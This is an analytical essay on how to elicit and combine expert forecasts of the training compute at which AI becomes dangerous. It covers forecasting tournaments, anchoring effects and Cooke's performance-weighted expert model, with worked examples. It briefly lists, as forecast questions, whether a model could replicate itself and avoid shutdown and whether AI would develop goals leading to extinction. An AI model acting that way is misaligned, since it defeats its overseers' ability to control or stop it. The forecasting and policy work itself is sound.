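One possible reason is that AI catastrophes have no base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Forecasters can estimate one for pandemics. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, found that pandemic deaths had risen above the equivalent of about a million a year four times in the past century. That is a 4% chance each year, or 33.5% over a decade (1 − 0.96^10). Forecasters can then adjust the figure for better medicine or new pathogens.

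Forecasters have to choose which past events to compare AI with. Sceptics in the 2023 project tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These starting points lead to very different forecasts before anyone considers AI itself. Astral Codex Ten found a similar pattern across the XPT. Experts and superforecasters roughly agreed on natural pandemics and global warming, where there is a clear record, but disagreed about events that had never happened. The amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous is slightly easier to estimate, because experts can at least look at how existing models improved with compute.

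The choice of experts probably affects the estimates too. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. LEAP chose its experts differently and got lower figures, which fits this explanation. The organisers of the 2023 project selected people because they disagreed, so 20% and 0.12% show how far apart two camps can be but not how common either view is. Concern does extend beyond effective altruism. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour that without expecting a catastrophe, so the survey doesn't show whether 12% or 2% is typical.

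Estimates of very small probabilities may also depend on how the organisers ask for them. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But nobody knows how much smaller. A compute panel could test for this by asking some experts for the chance that danger begins below 10^24 FLOP as a percentage and others for the same chance as "one in how many".

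Different expectations about AI progress explain part of the gap. After the XPT, the institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to suppose that AGI, or "transformative AI", would arrive by 2070. Transformative AI meant AI that raised world economic output at least 15% above its previous record in a single year. The table compares the median probabilities of extinction by 2100.

| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
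|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |

The disagreement shrinks only slightly in relative terms when both groups assume AGI will be built, but by about half on a logarithmic scale when they assume transformative AI. The second result happens to match McCluskey's guess that about half the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become this century. The first row covers only people who took the later survey, so its figures differ from the main results. These are rounded medians from small groups, and, oddly, the experts thought transformative AI less dangerous than AGI.

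The sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 project also seem to have largely agreed that human-level AI would arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median year was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

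Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group and the sceptics had different expectations about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The difficulty of killing the last survivors cannot explain much of the gap, because the medians were still 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics when the question was about AI killing more than 60% of humanity.

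Views of society's response seem to matter more. Three of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts because governments were paying attention, and some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a catastrophe. The sceptics may also expect trouble to come later. They gave a 30% chance of some severe outcome from AI, including very low human wellbeing, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. A long delay would allow more time for safety work, so people who expect a slow transition often expect a good response too.

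### Running superforecasters' numbers through a compute model

One comparison from the XPT comes closer to the question of compute. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of when developers would be able to afford the training compute for transformative AI. It has two parts:

- a probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, which falls as algorithms improve
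- an estimate of the largest training run that anyone could afford in each year, based on the price of compute and developers' willingness to spend.

The first part closely resembles a distribution for danger-onset compute, although it came from one researcher's analysis rather than a structured elicitation. The XPT had no question asking for such a distribution, but it had questions about prices, spending and algorithmic progress. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's estimate of the compute needed. The model gave a chance of about 20% that this compute would be affordable by 2050, about 35% by 2070 and about 60% by 2100. When the institute asked superforecasters directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%.

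The superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 splits this ninefold difference into two parts. The first part, from 35% to 13%, is a factor of 2.7. Superforecasters may have thought that AGI needs more compute than Cotra estimated, or that compute would not be enough without new ideas. Either view would be a disagreement with Cotra about danger-onset compute. Several XPT teams argued that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which on a compute panel would mean a high probability of "never". The second part, from 13% to 3.75%, is a factor of 3.5 and concerns what happens after AGI arrives, specifically whether it would quickly transform the economy.

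This split is only rough. The definitions of AGI and transformative AI overlap, and only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions about inputs. Their answers were also inconsistent, since they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 3% chance of the same economic growth by 2100. Some of the difference between 3.75% and 35% may therefore come from people not connecting their answers to related questions. SHELF-style feedback on what the answers imply would reduce this problem on a compute panel.

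XPT experts of all kinds gave somewhat different inputs from superforecasters, but the model produced similar results from both. But when asked directly, the experts gave a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2070, over four times the superforecasters' figure. The two groups apparently had similar views on how much compute developers could afford, so they must have disagreed about how much would be enough or what would happen once developers had it, unless the experts' answers were also inconsistent.

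### Which disagreements are about compute

| Disagreement | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Whether today's methods can produce AGI, and with how much compute | Danger-onset compute |
| Whether a model could replicate by itself and avoid shutdown | Danger-onset compute for that capability |
| How long it takes to get from AGI to AI far beyond human ability | Both, because more demanding capabilities have their own danger-onset figures |
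| How much AGI would speed up the economy | What follows |
| Whether AI would develop goals that lead to extinction | Mostly what follows |
| How hard it would be to kill most people | Mostly what follows |
| How well society would respond | What follows |

Most of the largest remaining disagreements are about what happens afterward, so a panel that asks only about compute would probably find a smaller gap than the XPT's factor of eight. The 2026 AGI forecasts also suggest this, but not conclusively, because people can agree on a date for different reasons. For example, two forecasters might both expect AGI in 2047, one because they think it needs 10^28 FLOP and training runs will grow slowly, and the other because they think it needs 10^32 FLOP and runs will grow quickly. Their answers about a compute cap would differ by four orders of magnitude.

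If superforecasters give higher figures than AI experts for the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous, organisers should not assume that the higher figures are more reliable. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, superforecasters by more than AI experts.

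Even if experts and superforecasters agreed completely about compute, they would still estimate a cap's risk differently. For example, an expert and a superforecaster might both see a 10% chance that danger begins below 10^25 FLOP. If it does, and someone trains a dangerous model below that level, the expert might see a 20% chance of catastrophe and the superforecaster a 1% chance. The expert would then put the risk of allowing training up to 10^25 FLOP at 2%, and the superforecaster would put it at 0.1%. Organisers should ask both groups where danger begins and how likely a dangerous model is to cause catastrophe, and publish the two sets of answers separately, so that negotiators can tell which question people are arguing about.

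The superforecaster might still support the same cap as the expert. Despite their low estimates, the XPT's superforecasters said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

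## How today's largest models pull the answers

Knowing how much compute was used to train today's largest models gives experts some evidence about where danger begins. It can also distort their answers through anchoring, the tendency to keep estimates too close to a number one has just considered. If anchoring is strong, the panel's estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous will rise as the largest models' training compute grows, even when nobody has learned anything new about danger.

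### A wheel of fortune and a listing price

In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The medians were 20 points apart and the anchors 55, so the anchor's pull was 20/55, or 36%.

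Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman measured this pull in 1995 for a range of quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and found that it averaged about half. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated four of their questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups and found larger effects than the original study had.

Expertise gives limited protection against anchoring. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale gave estate agents different listing prices for the same house, then had them inspect and value it. The agents' valuations differed by about 41% of the gap between the listing prices, although most of the agents denied that the listing price had influenced them.

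Numbers that people just happen to see may have no effect. One study reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues could not reproduce this kind of result in 2020. The training compute of today's largest models is more like the number on the wheel, because experts on a compute panel would deliberately compare their estimates with it. Unlike the wheel's number, it carries real information, so some of its influence is legitimate.

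### Numbers that experts bring with them

The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. Developers have probably done larger runs since, but they rarely publish the figures. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, the LessWrong forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

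Anthropic has since given a lower figure for many of its models. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer published the company's record of pre-training loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and many "considerably less". Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models and is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more.

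Panellists might therefore put frontier scale anywhere from 10^26 to 10^27.1. Some will also think of the newest model, which is not always the largest. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could also act as anchors, especially for people who work on policy, and so could numbers in the question itself. The model question includes a ceiling of 10^35 FLOP, which might pull answers upwards. It also names gpt-oss-120B, and some experts will know that training it took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

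### What forecasters said about the largest training run

The closest evidence comes from the XPT, in which superforecasters and experts predicted in 2022 how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. One team explained that its lower estimates, including its median, "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier". Its higher estimates started from other figures, such as technology companies' budgets and the share of GDP that countries have spent on megaprojects.

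The superforecasters' figure was too low within a year. Hadshar compares it with an Epoch AI estimate of $60 million for the largest reasonable training run in 2023. Spending in 2024 has to be extrapolated from that estimate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would give about $144 million in 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year, which would give $210 million. On these figures, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of four to six, and the experts' by a factor of two to four.

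Outdated data could explain much of this without any psychological bias. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was running, and did not announce it until March 2023. Unreleased models counted towards the answer, yet Hadshar found that the forecasters did not highlight this possibility. Ajeya Cotra had guessed that secret training runs were already two to eight times as expensive as published ones. On the tournament's question about hardware prices, some forecasters used data so old that they predicted future prices above the current ones.

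A rough calculation can separate the effect of the outdated starting point from that of the modest multiplier, by extending the 2023 estimate of $60 million backwards and forwards at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year.

| | Forecasters | Later estimate | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run in 2022 | $10 million | $25 million | 2.5 |
| Growth from 2022 to 2024 | 3.5-fold | 5.8-fold | 1.6 |
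| Largest run in 2024 | $35 million | $144 million | 4.1 |

On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the error comes from the starting point and one-third from the multiplier. This split is only indicative, because the $10 million figure came from one team. The teams also had reasons to expect slow growth, including a shortage of training data and cost-cutting at Meta and Google. These reasons turned out to be poor guides, but misjudging the data supply is different from being unable to move away from a number. The forecasters also used "anchor" to mean a starting point they had chosen deliberately.

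The long-range forecasts look harder to defend. The superforecasters' medians implied that spending would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, reaching only about $300 million in 2050. At either of the later growth rates, spending would have passed that figure by the end of 2025. Cotra used company resources and past growth to forecast $1 billion for 2025, which was probably too high, but by a factor of less than three.

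Such errors matter when other estimates depend on them. Hadshar put the XPT forecasts for spending and algorithmic progress into Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI will arrive. The median arrival date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' forecasts and 2065 with the superforecasters'. The input for spending growth made the largest difference.

### Half weight on the frontier

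A simple model can show how anchoring might affect a compute panel. Suppose an expert's answer is a weighted average of the median they would give without an anchor and the anchor itself, both in log10 FLOP:

answer = (1 − w) × own median + w × anchor

Setting w at 0.5 matches the average pull in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiments, although someone who has studied the question for years might give the anchor much less weight. With frontier scale at 26.7, an expert whose own median is 29 would answer 27.85, and one whose own median is 25 would answer 25.85. The anchor would shrink the gap between them from four orders of magnitude to two, so the organisers would think the panel agreed more than it did.

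How anchoring changes the apparent risk of a cap depends on which quantiles the anchor pulls. The table shows the chance that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP for experts whose uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

| Expert's own median | No anchoring | Only the median moves halfway | Every quantile moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | 2% | 11% | 0.7% |
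| 10^25 | 75% | 54% | 58% |

The anchor weakens the second expert's warning whether it moves only the median or every quantile. For the first expert, it could multiply the stated risk by five if only the median moves, because the whole curve shifts towards the cap. If every quantile moves, the anchor could instead cut that risk by two-thirds, because the curve also becomes half as wide and the narrowing outweighs the shift.

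Anchored answers would also rise over time. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. If the anchor has half weight, experts' answers would rise by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year without any new evidence. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold, gives a rise of 0.30 to 0.39. After four years at the central rate, the panel's estimate would be about 25 times higher.

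That calculation assumes that every survey covers the same algorithms, so the correct answer doesn't change. If each survey covered the current year's algorithms instead, the correct answer would fall by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year at the threefold rate of progress. The estimate would move by half of that fall plus half of the frontier's growth, a net rise of 0.11 orders of magnitude a year. Negotiators would see an almost constant estimate while the compute needed for a dangerous model fell tenfold about every two years.

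### Learning from models that turned out safe

Answers can also rise for a good reason. Suppose an expert's distribution for danger-onset compute is normal in log10 FLOP, with a median of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.5, which implies a 37% chance that danger begins below 10^26.5 FLOP. If good evidence rules out that whole range, the expert should scale up the probabilities of the higher values so that they total 100%. The median then rises to about 27.7, and the chance that danger begins below 10^27 FLOP falls from 50% to 21%.

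Anchoring on a frontier at 26.7 would change the same distribution differently.

| Quantile, in log10 FLOP | Original | After ruling out values below 26.5 | After anchoring at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.1 | 26.7 | 25.9 |
| 50% | 27.0 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| 90% | 28.9 | 29.3 | 27.8 |

The 90% quantile gives the clearest evidence of anchoring. Learning that today's largest models are safe gives experts no reason to lower it, but anchoring pulls it down towards the compute used to train those models. Organisers could collect answers before and after a briefing on the largest models and check whether the high quantiles rise or fall.

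Repeated surveys make it harder to distinguish anchoring from a justified update. Suppose that a year later the largest models use five times as much training compute, and experts can rule out every threshold below 10^27.2. Their median estimate should then rise from 10^27.7 to 10^28.1. That increase of about 0.4 orders of magnitude is close to the 0.35 that anchoring alone would produce.

The evidence also has to be good enough to rule something out, and the absence of a disaster so far usually isn't. Danger-onset compute depends on what a model can do, and a model can have a dangerous capability that nobody has used to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity without waiting for a disaster. The absence of disasters is better evidence about what happens after a model has a capability, such as how often people misuse it and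 how well defences work.

A model's failure on a capability test is more relevant, but experts should allow for the chance that the test missed the capability. In the example above, the median moves from 27 to 27.7 if the test was certain to detect the capability. It should move only to 27.5 if the test would miss a real capability 30% of the time, and to 27.2 if it would miss one 70% of the time.

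The model's age also matters, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and the model question is about the methods of January 2027. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a team using the later methods could match Grok 4 with about 10^26 FLOP. A perfect test that Grok 4 failed would therefore rule out only values below roughly 10^26 FLOP, not everything up to the 10^26.7 FLOP used to train it.

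### Percentages, odds and scenarios

The answer format can influence experts as much as the numbers in the question. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, reports the medians from the 2023 test, mentioned in the previous section, that compared percentages with odds. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among those who answered as "1 in X", a difference of about 750,000-fold.

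The second group also saw examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The examples may have acted as anchors, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the format. Percentages may also act as anchors, because 1% looks like the smallest sensible answer to someone who doesn't think of using decimals. A compute panel could avoid part of this problem by collecting quantiles in FLOP and using them to calculate the chance of danger below each cap.

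Bouchard objected mainly to a LEAP question that described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked which would best match reality. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. No scenario described stagnation. Bouchard argued that labelling this much progress "slow" would raise people's expectations.

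One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some participants thought AI had already reached it. Another commenter noted that the average answer for the slow scenario was only 28%, so respondents did not seem to find it too ambitious. Bouchard answered that a high figure could equally have been taken as proof that the wording did no harm. Bouchard is right, because only comparing two versions of a question can show how much the wording matters. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation was 2047 when the question was about "tasks" and 2116 when it was about "occupations".

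The report also gave the answers as the probability of each scenario, but the question was what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The institute corrected the report. One forecaster who took part admitted describing the question wrongly too, which suggests that others may have misread it.

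Organisers of a compute panel could test their wording by asking half the experts how much training compute makes AI dangerous in FLOP, and the other half for the same threshold as a multiple of the largest training run so far. If the second group's answers, converted into FLOP, are much closer to the size of that run, asking for a multiple has strengthened the anchor. The organisers should use FLOP for the main result in any case, because experts who disagree about the size of the largest run would mean different amounts of compute by "ten times the largest run".

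Asking experts about a measure other than training compute would not stop today's models from influencing their answers. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for companies to pace AI development with common limits based partly on pre-training loss. Both companies have now published their loss curves, so a panel asked to choose a dangerous level of loss would have the latest point on each curve in mind.

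### Ways to weaken the anchor

Warning experts about anchoring is unlikely to prevent it. Timothy Wilson and colleagues found in 1996 that neither warnings nor a prize for accuracy removed the effect. SHELF asks for the upper and lower limits before the median, which is easy to do but may not help much either, because an expert can set both limits by counting three orders of magnitude up and down from the compute used to train today's largest models.

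Asking for reasons against the anchor looks more promising. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price had less influence on those who had first given reasons why it might be wrong. Members of a compute panel could write down why danger might begin far below frontier scale and why it might begin far above. For example, it might begin far below if a specialised model is enough, or far above if the capability needs skills that improve slowly with compute.

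Randomised anchors would measure the pull directly. Half the panel's briefing notes could mention the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the other half could mention Nesov's projection that the largest training run of 2031 will take about 10^29.3. Both groups would receive genuine information. If their median answers were 27.0 and 28.3, the pull would be 1.3/4.3, or about 30%. The formula for anchored answers can then be reversed to recover what each group would have said without an anchor:

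(27.0 − 0.3 × 25) / 0.7 ≈ 27.9

(28.3 − 0.3 × 29.3) / 0.7 ≈ 27.9

The two results agree because the calculation assumes that the notes explain the whole difference between the groups. On a small panel, the difference could easily be due to chance. If experts' answers have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten has a standard error of 0.9 orders of magnitude. With a hundred people in each group, it falls to about 0.3. A SHELF workshop is far too small for this test, so the organisers would have to run it in a larger survey beforehand. The test also can't measure how much frontier scale itself pulls the answers, because both groups already know that scale.

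If a panel is too small for randomisation, the organisers could give every expert several reference points spread over a wide range. Cotra's model includes some that don't depend on today's AI. It estimates that a human brain performs around 10^24 FLOP from birth to adulthood, and that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed around 10^41. These figures might stop experts from treating the frontier as the natural centre of the scale. They could also create a new centre, just as the choice of bins can influence answers in the roulette method, so the organisers should explain what each figure measures and why it might be irrelevant.

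Repeating the survey would show whether answers track the size of the largest training runs. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute is running its LEAP survey for three years, and a survey like that could include a compute question. Each round should assume algorithms from the same date and ask experts how large they think the biggest training run is. It should also include a control question about a quantity in FLOP that new AI models provide no evidence about, such as the computation a human brain performs in thirty years. If answers to the control question rise each time a larger training run sets a new record, anchoring is the likely cause, and the organisers should suspect that it also explains part of any rise in estimates of danger-onset compute.

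## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by tested performance

An equally weighted average gives an overconfident or anchored expert the same share as a careful one. Cooke's classical model instead gives each expert a performance weight, or share of the combined answer, based on how well they answer seed questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the method in the 1980s. He called it classical because, as in classical hypothesis testing, it treats an expert's stated probabilities as a hypothesis and tests them against the true answers to the seed questions.

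### What the experts answer

Experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the seed questions and the target question. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) argue that seed and target questions should have exactly the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. Experts should not know the answer to a seed question, but they should know enough to give a useful range.

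The best seed questions ask experts to predict results in the same field that will be known soon after they answer. In Hanea and Nane's example, the target is the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. In November 2019, the organisers ask about the share in 2015–2018, which will appear in an official report due in December. Unpublished past results are a reasonable substitute, and past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Finding suitable seed questions is the main difficulty in using the method to estimate how much training compute makes AI dangerous.

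Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the experts have a full day and no more than 35 target questions.

### Scoring accuracy

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to each seed into four bins: below the 5% quantile, from there to the median, from the median to the 95% quantile, and above it. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these bins in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count how many of the M true answers fell into each bin and divide by M to get the observed proportions, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). They measure the mismatch with a quantity called relative entropy:

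I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing. The mismatch is zero if s equals p and grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert and many seeds, 2M × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for this kind of test. The expert's statistical accuracy is the p-value:

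accuracy = probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2M × I(s, p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. The table gives the results for three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | 2M × I(s, p) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
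| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 15.7 | 0.001 |
| C | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |

B's 90% intervals missed six of the ten answers, which would almost never happen to a well-calibrated expert. A has the highest score possible with ten seeds. A perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds, because with ten it would require half an answer to fall into a bin. An expert whose intervals were wide enough to contain all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, would still score 0.55, so this measure barely penalizes underconfidence.

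The difference between A and C means less than it seems to. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with exactly these records who gave the same 5% and 95% quantiles on every question. They differed only on four medians, which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. The rule counts a true answer equal to the median as falling below it, so these four correct medians unbalanced that expert's middle bins. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring fine differences, but those differences still affect the weights because the formula multiplies by the exact score.

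### Information, the cut-off and the weight

An expert can be accurate by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards concentrated distributions. The score for one question is:

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

The p values are the same four probabilities as before, and each r is the share of a background range that the bin covers. To set that range, the organisers start with the span from the panel's lowest 5% quantile to its highest 95% quantile, widen it if necessary to include a seed's true answer, and then extend it by 10% of its length at each end. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the range scores zero. The organisers average each expert's information over the seeds.

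An expert's unadjusted weight is their accuracy score times their information score if their accuracy is at least a cut-off, α, and zero otherwise. Dividing each weight by the panel's total gives the final shares. Suppose experts A, B and C have average information scores of 0.8, 2.0 and 1.4, and α is 0.05.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 55% |
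| B | 0.001 | 2.0 | 0.003 | 0% |
| C | 0.39 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 45% |

Expert B is the most informative but would get only 0.2% of the weight even without the cut-off. Accuracy scores often differ by factors of thousands and information scores by a factor of two or three, so the weights depend mostly on accuracy.

The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) explains that with a cut-off, experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe. The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value. Analysts often try each expert's accuracy in turn as the cut-off, score the resulting combined distribution on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keep the cut-off that produces the best-scoring combination.

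### Combining the answers

The experts might give the following quantiles, in log10 FLOP, for the compute at which danger begins. The model spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. On this scale, 10^26 is halfway between A's 5% quantile and median, so A's probability that danger begins below 10^26 FLOP is 5% plus half of 45%, or 27.5%.

| Expert | 5% | 50% | 95% | Chance below 10^26 |
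|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 28 | 34 | 27.5% |
| B | 28 | 29 | 30 | 3% |
| C | 25 | 26.5 | 30 | 35% |

Performance weighting gives a combined chance of 0.55 × 27.5% + 0.45 × 35%, or 31%. Equal weighting gives 22%, because B's confident answer gets a third of the weight.

The organisers have to average the experts' probabilities, not their quantiles. Averaging the three experts' quantiles would put the chance that the answer is below 10^26 at only 12%. If two experts' 90% intervals were 10^25 to 10^26 and 10^31 to 10^32, the averaged interval would be 10^28 to 10^29, where neither expects the answer to be. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that distributions made by averaging quantiles failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

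### Why compute needs a logarithmic range

The calculation above measures distance in orders of magnitude. If the range were in plain FLOP, spreading A's 45% evenly between 10^24 and 10^28 would put 99% of it above 10^26. The probability A assigns to danger below 10^26 would fall from 27.5% to 5.4%, even though A's quantiles had not changed. The 10% extension would also take the range below zero FLOP. A's information score on this question would rise from 0.04 to 5.6, because the bin between A's first two quantiles would cover less than a millionth of the range. Hanea and Nane recommend, as a rule of thumb from experience, a logarithmic range when answers span more than four orders of magnitude.

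Even on a logarithmic scale, the limits of the range affect the scores. They matter most with item weights, a variant that replaces each expert's average information with the information in their answer to the question at hand. Colson and Cooke say that analysts use item weights more often than the fixed weights described above. With a range from 10^23 to 10^35 FLOP, A's information on the target question is 0.04 and C's is 0.61. C's item weight is therefore 89% and A's is 11%, although A did better on the seeds. An expert who admits to being very uncertain about danger-onset compute could lose nearly all influence over the answer.

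Suppose a fourth expert, D, gives a 5% quantile of 10^19 FLOP and fails the seed test. D gets zero weight, but D's answer still extends the range down to 10^17.5 (the upper end is fixed at 10^35, the ceiling in the model question). On the longer range, A scores 0.32 and C scores 0.92, and A's item weight rises from 11% to 42%. Cooke notes that a wider range generally makes all experts look informative and shrinks the relative differences between them.

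The lower tail changes too. C specified only that 5% of the probability lies below 10^25, and the model spreads that 5% down to the bottom of the range. D's answer therefore raises C's chance of danger below 10^24 from 2.5% to 4.3%. For negotiators considering a cap of 10^24, the analyst's choice of range would matter more than C's answers. The organisers should fix the range before they see any answers, report results for a second range as well, and ask for a 1% quantile, even though ten seed questions are too few to test it.

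### The validation record

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to March 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Performance weighting had a higher combined score (accuracy × information) than equal weighting in all but one study. But that comparison is in-sample, meaning it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result.

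A fairer test is cross-validation, which sets the weights with some seeds and judges the result on the others. Colson and Cooke used 80% of each study's seeds to set the weights and averaged over every possible split. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the methods were equally good. Its combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weighting, down from 3.4 times in-sample. The advantage also depended on having at least one good expert, with a ratio of 1.5 where the best expert's accuracy was above 0.05 and 1.1 where it was below.

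*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the record to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better than equal weighting in cross-validation in 42 of them. It did better because its distributions were narrower; its average accuracy was slightly lower (0.43 versus 0.54). With ten seed questions, each test uses only two held-out answers, too few to reveal a moderate loss of accuracy. Narrower distributions are useful for many decisions, but one that is too narrow could make a dangerous compute cap look safe.

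Some of the evidence does not depend on the model's own scores. Colson and Cooke cite Eggstaff and colleagues, who analyzed older studies and compared the two methods' medians in 75 million held-out predictions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of them.

### The critics and Cooke's replies

The decision analyst Robert Clemen first asked whether the method would also work on questions that had not been used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng repeated the test with more studies and found a significant advantage across a set of 28 studies but not across a set of 40.

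Cooke replied that removing one seed at a time is biased against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, five heads and four tails remain. Performance weighting then gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst scores that forecast against the removed tail. Repeating this for each of the ten tosses gives the actual results a probability nearly 90 times lower than the 50% forecast does.

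The bias is real, though two experts with exactly opposite errors are an extreme case. It should also affect tests that hold out 20% of the seeds, so the 26 wins out of 33 may understate the method's advantage. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those the standard software produces.

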